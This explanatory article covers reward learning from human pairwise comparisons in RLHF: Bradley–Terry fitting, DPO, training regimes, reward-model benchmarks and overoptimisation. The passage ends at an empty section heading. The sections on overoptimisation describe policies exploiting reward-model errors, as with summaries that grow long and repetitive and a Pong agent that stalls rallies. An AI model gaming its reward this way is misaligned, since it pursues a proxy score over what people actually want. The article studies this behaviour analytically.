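# Reward learning from human pairwise comparisons and the cost of retraining

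## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons?

Reward learning from comparisons is a way to train an AI system on human judgment when nobody can write a formula for a good result. People choose the better of two outputs. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score any single output, and the system then trains to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call the system in training the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

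In the standard version, developers collect comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and refit it from scratch on the full set after collecting more. They can instead adjust the model a little after each new batch, and perhaps also let the learner choose which comparisons people make. Reported gains from these changes range from none to a more than tenfold cut in the number of comparisons needed.

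### Why people compare outputs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number that measures how well the policy did. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done come with no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write that function. A robot trained on a rough substitute may score well on it and still not do what its owner wanted. People can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but not for a robot with many joints and a body very different from ours. They can still recognise a good result, and learning from comparisons uses that ability.

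Written text has the same difficulty. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries for ROUGE and, separately, for a reward model fitted to human choices. People preferred the summaries optimised for the reward model.

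Researchers ask people to choose between two outputs, rather than score each out of ten, mostly because people are bad at scoring. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with absolute scores. Judging answers is also easier than writing them. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter current to 2026, treats this as a core reason the method works, since a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to produce either. But a comparison is only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the label records only which one was less wrong.

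Many tasks now have an answer that can be checked. A solution to a maths problem can be compared with the known result, and a program can be run against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no reward model fitted to human preferences, but it has not replaced comparisons. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph from November 2026, Chen, Chi and colleagues name both techniques as ways to improve how language models follow instructions, behave safely and reason. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on the subject, Lambert assigns comparisons to questions with no right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. The lecture opens with an example, two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish.

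It is harder to say how much of this comparing people still do. According to Lambert, many teams new to the method use an AI judge or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels, and the mix of human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is not public.

### Why a reward model stands in for people

A policy produces too many outputs during training for a person to score them all in practice. It learns by repeatedly producing an output, receiving a score and shifting slightly. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarising policies for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one output, on 60,000 human labels, which is more than thirty scored outputs per label. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million episodes in a training run, while their entire published dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

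The imbalance is even greater in game-playing and robotics. Some of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used take thousands of hours of play to learn, and their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At that pace, two million judgments would take one person between 1,600 and 2,800 hours, and reading a post and two summaries of it takes much longer than watching two clips.

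The reward model predicts which outputs people would choose, and the policy trains to score well on those predictions. This lets human comparisons guide training on many more outputs than people have judged. It also means that any error in the predictions becomes part of what the policy is rewarded for.

### One turn of the loop

In one of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, a young man has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do when they get there.

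The prompt is the post, and the outputs are two summaries of it. In one, the poster mentions a trip to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what they should bring and do. In the other, he mentions a first date, the cycling and his nerves, and asks for tips.

A labeller reads both summaries and picks one. The labellers on this project had written guidance that put faithfulness to the post first, with clarity and accuracy next. Suppose this labeller picks the summary that mentions the first date, because that date is the reason the man is asking. Another labeller might pick the other summary. When two labellers saw the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, and most pairs went to only one person, so each stored choice is noisy evidence about which summary is better.

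The reward model gives each summary a score, and before it has learned from this pair, it may well give the rejected summary the higher score. Training adjusts its parameters so that the chosen summary's score rises relative to the other's. In the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices, the probability that a person prefers one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. After training on tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model can score a summary of a post that no labeller has read.

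The next step is the policy update, in which the policy writes a summary of another post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the policy moved too far from the model it started as, partly to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Nearly all the scoring happens in this step, and no person takes part in it.

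The updated policy writes differently, so developers can collect comparisons on its new summaries and repeat the process. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from the policies trained on comparisons writing longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still beat the human-written summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

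### From taste tests to chatbots

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind reward learning from comparisons in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main uses. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with labellers picking the best of four continuations or summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT and made RLHF famous. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter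 InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Four regimes

All of these projects used the same loop, but they differed in how often they ran it and what they carried over between iterations. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the loop at Google DeepMind, and its definitions are useful for classifying work in the field.

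| Regime | Whose outputs people compare | When the reward model changes | Who picks the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The initial policy's | Once, after all the comparisons are in | Chance |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy's, replaced each round | At the end of each round, by a fresh fit to everything collected so far | Chance |
| Online RLHF | The current policy's, which shifts after every batch | After every batch, by a small adjustment | Chance |
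| Online RLHF with active selection | The current policy's, which shifts after every batch | After every batch, by a small adjustment | The learner |

In these experiments, each batch had 64 prompts with one comparison each, and a large model trained on real human feedback made the choices in place of people. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons on text from the initial policy. Periodic RLHF also uses text from newer policies, but updates the policy only between rounds. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. After each round, they reset both the reward model and the policy to their starting parameters and retrained them on all the comparisons collected so far. Online RLHF updates both models slightly after every batch of 64 comparisons, without resetting them.

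The two online regimes differ only in how they choose which pair of outputs the rater compares. For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen outputs, giving 120 possible pairs. Plain online RLHF picks two outputs at random. With active selection, the learner keeps many slightly different estimates of the reward and selects the pair on which they disagree most. This disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

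Papers use these terms inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues called their data collection "online", but they refitted the reward model from a fresh start 19 times during training while the policy continued without a restart, which is closer to periodic RLHF. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, used "offline" for alternating between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on everything collected so far, which is also periodic RLHF. Chen and colleagues use "online" for any scheme that keeps collecting comparisons as the policy improves, even one that refits the reward model to the full dataset every time. InstructGPT falls between offline and periodic RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues note that the steps can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

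The oldest of these systems most resembles the newest regime. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues updated the reward model throughout training and used disagreement among several reward models to choose questions. Later work on language models moved away from this for practical reasons. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting every label up front made training much simpler, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted large batches as part of an effort to get better labels. By the time of *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations were offline.

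### Online and active are separate choices

The fourth regime makes two changes to offline RLHF, and a system can make either one without the other. "Online" describes when the models update and whose outputs people see, while "active" describes who picks the pairs.

Online methods often collect comparisons without actively selecting them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes simple online algorithms as exploring passively, because their comparisons vary only through randomness in the policy's outputs and are not selected to target what the reward model has yet to learn.

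Learning can also be active without being online. A learner can choose which pairs a person should compare even when all the outputs were written in advance by a policy that never changes. Asghari and colleagues describe earlier work, by some of the same researchers, that came close to this. The learner chose its questions based on uncertainty and kept improving its reward model, while the language model stayed the same.

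Christiano and colleagues tested the choice of comparisons and the timing of their collection separately. One variant of their system kept collecting comparisons throughout training but picked them at random. Another collected all its comparisons at the beginning. Tests like these are needed because when an online active learner outperforms offline RLHF, either change could explain the improvement. To attribute it to the choice of comparisons, an experiment has to compare the active learner with one that updates just as often, on outputs from its own current policy, but picks its pairs at random.

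## How does the standard method fit a reward model?

Fitting a reward model means finding the parameters that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the probabilities.

### From two scores to a loss

Let x stand for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two outputs, and r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to output y. The probability that a person prefers y₁ is

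P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

Once a person has chosen, call the chosen output y₊ and the rejected one y₋. The loss for that comparison is

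loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero if the model gave the person's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Developers add up the losses over the whole dataset and search for the parameters with the lowest total, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, identifies it as logistic regression on reward differences.

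The search works by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and stepping the other way. Write Δ for the chosen output's score minus the rejected one's, and ∇r for the direction in parameter space that raises a score fastest. Then

gradient = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × [∇r(x, y₊) − ∇r(x, y₋)]

A step against this gradient raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score. The size of the change scales with 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the rejected score is much higher than the chosen one. A mislabelled pair can therefore have a large effect on a model that had ranked it correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradient as largest when the two scores are similar, which isn't quite right.

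Suppose the reward model scores the two summaries of the beach-date post, giving 1.2 to the one that mentions the first date and 0.4 to the other. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first-date summary is 0.69.

| Labeller picks | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Factor 1 − σ(Δ) | First-date score after one step | Other score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
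| First-date summary | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.2 → 1.231 | 0.4 → 0.369 |
| Other summary | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 1.2 → 1.131 | 0.4 → 0.469 |

The last two columns treat the scores as numbers that training can change directly, with a step size of 0.1. In a real model both scores depend on the same parameters, so an update also changes the scores of summaries that nobody has compared. This is how the model generalises, and it can make those scores more or less accurate.

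If 100 people judged this pair and 69 picked the first-date summary, the pushes would cancel because 69 × 0.31 equals 31 × 0.69, and the gap would stay at 0.8. The fit thus converts the amount of disagreement among people into the size of a reward difference.

### Why only differences matter

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8, so the probability, the loss and the gradient on the scores stay the same. In general, Chen and colleagues show that adding any amount c(x), which can differ between prompts, to the scores of all outputs for a prompt x leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. If one post's best summary scores 3 and another's scores 1, the difference may therefore be only an arbitrary offset.

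The offset does not change which policy is best, because a policy chooses among outputs for the same prompt and the offset shifts all their scores equally. It does matter when interpreting the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream results, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute value. If a model is well calibrated, people pick an output about 69% of the time when the model gives it a 0.69 probability of being preferred.

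The size of a gap does carry information. Doubling it from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83.

### The network and its training

Most reward models are language models with one part replaced. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents what it has read as a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers remove that layer and attach a scalar head, which computes a single number:

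r(x, y) = w · h + b

In this formula, h is the hidden state at the last token, after the network has read the prompt and the whole output; w is a list of weights as long as h; and b is a constant. Since b adds the same amount to every score, comparisons can't be used to estimate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* gives a range of model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, with larger models generally performing better on new text.

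*CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, attached a head with random initial weights to language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the head and the whole network beneath it for two passes over the data, in batches of 32 pairs.

Two passes over the data, or epochs, is already a lot in this field. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) is the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses. Cohere found that reward models tended to memorise their training comparisons, and that performance collapsed in a second epoch. It therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data. The first stage, which supplied most of the labels, was one epoch over about 4 million comparisons that Cohere classed as lower quality and relabelled with an ensemble of other reward models. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with batches of 16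 instead of 1,024 and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high.

The collapse does not always happen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions and listed the best one for each combination of starting model and data. Eight of the eighteen listed models had trained for two epochs. The number of epochs that is safe probably depends on the data and the network, and measuring accuracy on held-out pairs is the way to find it.

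Cohere also used soft labels. A soft label q is a target probability, and the loss becomes

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

with Δ now the first output's score minus the second's. Under a hard label, where q is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so nothing stops a model that sees the same pair again and again from driving the scores apart. A soft label has a best gap, the one at which σ(Δ) equals q. Cohere gave its most trusted comparisons a label of 0.999, for which the best gap is 6.9, and gave trusted ties 0.5, for which it is zero. Other labels in the second stage reflected how strongly people preferred one output, or came from ensembles.

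### Pairwise models and ensembles

The design described so far is pointwise, meaning it scores one output at a time. A pairwise model takes two outputs together and predicts which one a person would choose. It can represent patterns of preference that no set of single scores can, but it is awkward to use in training. Ranking sixteen outputs takes sixteen evaluations with a pointwise model and up to 120 with a pairwise one, and most reinforcement learning algorithms use one number per output.

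*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, includes both pointwise and pairwise reward models. One pointwise model picked the better of two reports 61% of the time, while one pairwise model did so 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two had different base models and training data, so this is weak evidence about the designs.

The reward estimates that an active learner compares form an ensemble. Training a full-size network for each would take a lot of compute, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) puts a set of small networks on top of a single frozen language model. The mean of their outputs is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Suppose the two summaries have mean scores of 1.2 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Moving each score one standard deviation away from the other widens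 the gap to 1.4, and moving each toward the other narrows it to 0.2. The probability that a labeller prefers the first-date summary then lies between 0.55 and 0.80. A single reward model would give only one probability, 0.69.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Chen and colleagues set out the derivation, which starts from the usual policy update, with its penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the starting model. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward r, the best policy π is then

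π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. In other words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward outputs. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is exactly the kind of offset that comparisons ignore. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss makes Z(x) cancel and leaves

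DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Every term is a probability that the two language models can compute. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 in the example corresponds to a policy that makes the chosen summary about 3,000 times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference policy did. This change is spread over all the tokens of the two summaries, so the average change per token is much smaller.

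A policy trained this way contains an implicit reward model, because the log ratio between its probabilities and those of the reference policy works as a score. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, tested DPO policies in this role alongside ordinary reward models.

It is unclear whether DPO gives better policies than training against a reward model. Malik and colleagues acknowledge reports that direct methods like DPO often do. In their experiments, the best policy trained against a reward model beat a DPO policy trained on the same kind of comparisons, but they had tried seventeen reward models and various settings to find that best policy.

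### What theory guarantees about the fit

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the maximum-likelihood fit under the simplifying assumption that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and output, and θ is the list of weights to learn. This amounts to freezing the language model and training only the scalar head, so d is the length of the hidden state. Developers usually train the whole network, which the guarantee does not cover.

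With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the fitted weights is at most roughly

C × κ × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

where C is a constant. Halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed.

The coefficient κ measures how uninformative a comparison can become. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest value of 1 / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))] over all the gaps Δ that the model allows, which equals 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ) at the widest gap. κ is 4 if all outputs are equally good, about 150 if the widest gap is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10. κ grows exponentially because wide gaps produce nearly unanimous labels. To tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, a developer has to determine whether the worse output wins 0.7% or 0.25% of the time, which takes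 a great many comparisons.

Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172, with a standard deviation of 85, while training a reward model on a public dataset. This corresponds to a widest gap of just over 5. Taken literally, the bound would require around 1,800 times as many comparisons at this κ as at κ = 4. That figure is a poor basis for a labelling budget because the bound covers the worst case, and Li and colleagues also offer a one-pass update with a better guarantee.

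Coverage is a more serious problem, because the bound measures error only along directions in which the compared outputs differed. If the two summaries in every pair were equally formal, no number of comparisons would show how people value formality. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that if choosing the best output depends on a feature difference that cannot be formed by combining the differences in the data, then two reward functions exist that fit the data equally well, and any algorithm fails on at least one of them. Where the data do cover the needed differences, their own method's expected loss from choosing the wrong output shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, at a rate that depends on how much higher the best output's reward is than the others'.

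Choosing the output with the highest fitted reward can fail even when the data have adequate coverage. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with only four possible outputs in which a policy that always makes this choice loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons are collected. Such a policy can choose an output whose score is high because few people judged it. Their remedy, called pessimism, lowers the scores of outputs that the data cover poorly. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see the penalty that keeps InstructGPT close to its starting model as a rough version of the same idea.

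### Where the assumptions fail

All of this takes the Bradley–Terry model as true, and it is easy to construct cases where it isn't.

The model uses the same reward scale for all labellers. Suppose half of them pick the first-date summary nine times in ten, and the other half pick its rival nine times in ten. The pooled choices split evenly, so the two summaries get equal scores, just as they would if every labeller were indifferent. If one group instead makes up 60% of the labellers, its preferred summary scores higher and the policy learns to write that summary for everyone.

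The usual reply is that a reward model only describes what a particular group of labellers chose under particular instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Clearer instructions can reduce the differences between labellers, and a developer who wants to preserve them can add information about the labeller to the reward model's input. In either case, someone still has to decide whose preferences the policy should serve.

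Reward gaps also have to add up. If output A scores 0.8 higher than B, and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A must score 1.6 higher than C, which means A should be chosen over C 83% of the time. Pooled choices can instead form a cycle, even when each labeller is consistent. For example, if one labeller ranks the outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit gives all three outputs the same score.

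A defender of the method can answer that equal scores are reasonable here, since the circle has no best output. Some researchers prefer to drop the scores and train the policy through a game, to win comparisons against an opponent. According to Chen and colleagues, these game-based methods are less prone to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward.

Finally, the standard method assumes that the amount of noise in people's choices depends only on the reward gap. This is unlikely to hold in real labelling work. Most people can tell quickly which of two jokes is funnier, but finding a mistake in a long proof takes effort, and a tired labeller may guess. If labellers guess on 30% of comparisons, a true preference of 69% shows up as 63%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.55.

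Guessing of this kind does limited damage because it pulls the share of labels favouring the better output towards 50% but not below it. With enough labels, the better output still comes out ahead. Soft labels also help, because a doubtful comparison can get a target close to 0.5. Neither more labels nor soft labels correct a bias that labellers share. If labellers consistently favour longer answers, the fitted model treats length as quality, and more labels reinforce the error.

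### How researchers score reward models

The obvious test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out human comparisons, but label noise limits how high that accuracy can be. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair of summaries were equally hard to judge, each labeller would have picked the more popular summary 83% of the time, and even a perfect reward model could predict no more than 83% of individual labels.

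Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 around outputs that can be judged right or wrong by something other than one person's taste. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four outputs per prompt and succeeds if the only correct one gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers.

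The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%.

| Domain | What the reward model has to recognise | Top model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | The appropriate choice between helping and refusing | 96.7 |
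| Focus | The answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | All the right answers, without a strong favourite among them | 81.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5% but had the highest maths score, 89.8%. These 2025 figures are probably no longer the best available. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results from another benchmark, RM-Bench, on which a model related to the Skywork model scored 96.0%, compared with the Skywork model's 92.8%. The related model does not appear among the top models on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is still in use, for instance in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which combines it with tests based on human preferences and on checkable answers.

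Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. Cohere's reward model scored 92.7% on the original RewardBench, but leading models typically score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

A high benchmark score helps most when the reward model's task resembles the benchmark. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects one. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers.

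The link is much weaker when the reward model trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used seventeen reward models to train copies of one policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they came from a different starting model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with poorer results after training.

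A reward model may be less accurate on the new outputs its policy keeps producing during training than on a benchmark's fixed outputs. In RewardBench 2, those fixed outputs come mostly from a pool of twenty other language models.

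## Why does a fitted reward model go out of date?

A reward model normally stays the same while a policy trains against it, but the policy's outputs keep changing. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. When this goes far enough, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

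### How training finds the errors

Suppose developers collect comparisons on summaries of 20 to 40 words. Within that range, longer summaries tend to be better because they have room for details such as dates. Labellers pick them more often, so the reward model learns to score longer summaries higher, which is accurate for the summaries in the data.

The policy then trains against these scores and writes longer summaries, which are better at first. By 60 words they contain everything worth saying, and by 100 they repeat themselves. No labeller has compared summaries of that length, so the data don't show that the benefit stops. The score keeps rising with length, so training keeps rewarding longer summaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses answer length to illustrate the problem. It describes policies in the InstructGPT setting that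 wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Random errors also inflate the score. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and training favours both. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that an output scoring s points above average then has an expected true reward only

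s × Var(reward) / [Var(reward) + Var(noise)]

above average, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But the true reward still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors on outputs unlike those in the reward model's data.

More comparisons like those already collected reduce the noise. Comparisons on the policy's new outputs also show where the reward model extrapolates badly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly separates these sources of error in a theoretical bound, with one term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs. Collecting data closer to the current policy can shrink that term, but the analysis gives no rule for how many labels to collect.

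### Three things that can change

Policy training changes the outputs, but the prompts can change too, and so can the choices people would make.

| What changes | Example | What happens to the old comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's outputs | Summaries grow from 40 words to 100 | Still correct, but about outputs the policy rarely writes now |
| The prompts | Users start submitting legal contracts | Still correct, but about a different task |
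| People's preferences or the labelling instructions | New guidance puts brevity ahead of detail | Some are now wrong |

In the first two cases, developers can keep the old comparisons and add new ones. If preferences or instructions have changed, the old comparisons can train the reward model on a standard that people no longer hold.

These causes often occur together. In a chatbot, the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies in the conversation, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the outputs.

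### The 2017 tests

Christiano and colleagues isolated the effect of a changing policy unusually well in their tests of individual design choices. The labels came from each task's true reward, so preferences could not change, and the tasks stayed the same.

The variant that collected all its comparisons at the beginning performed poorly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. Christiano and colleagues argue that this happens because the agent encounters different situations as it improves, and a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. On the Atari games, this variant had 5,000 labels and the full system had 5,500, a difference probably too small to explain the poor performance.

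The variant that picked comparisons at random did better than the full system on some tasks. The tests therefore support collecting comparisons throughout training more clearly than selecting them by disagreement, although each result is an average of only three to five runs.

On Atari, the full system trained its reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would still have enough influence after many had been collected.

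### How far a policy can safely move

Measuring overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive because establishing a policy's real quality at each stage of training takes many labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels, and trained policies against the smaller models.

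Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, from the initial policy. KL is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over outputs y that the trained policy π writes, where π₀ is the initial policy. At a KL of 3, the trained policy typically makes its own outputs about 20 times as likely as the initial policy did. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in true reward followed

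R(d) = d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d × (α − β d) for best-of-N sampling

Here α describes the benefit of early optimisation and β how quickly that benefit erodes. Both depend on the reward model. The true reward rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the formula predicts a policy no better than the initial one.

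The formulas are fits to data, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the benefit eroded more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve true reward over one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

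The usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the true reward at any given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The simulated rater also limits what we can learn about people from these curves. It labelled without noise, and it may have shared errors with the smaller models, which had the same architecture. The experiment left out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

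### What later work found

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found that repeated rounds of new comparisons reduce overoptimisation but do not eliminate it.

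Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL allowed, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The KL limit should therefore grow in step with log M, so with ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by only about 2.3. A tighter limit misses possible gains, and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

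Aouad and colleagues tested how peak true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward models, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in peak true reward, while a linear function of M explained 57%. Log M fit almost as well as its square root, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than that for the exact formula. All the outputs came from one fixed policy. The theory assumes that pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it does not cover a learner that chooses new comparisons based on earlier answers.

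A fixed reward model doesn't always fail as its policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an AI judge rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on tasks with an answer key. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers earned no extra reward. The run was short, and quality on these tasks does not depend on taste, but it shows that a policy can change somewhat without finding errors in the judge to exploit.

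*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) both treat it as normal for a fixed reward model to become unreliable once the policy moves away from the reward model's data. Both propose adapting the reward model during training.

### When prompts or preferences change

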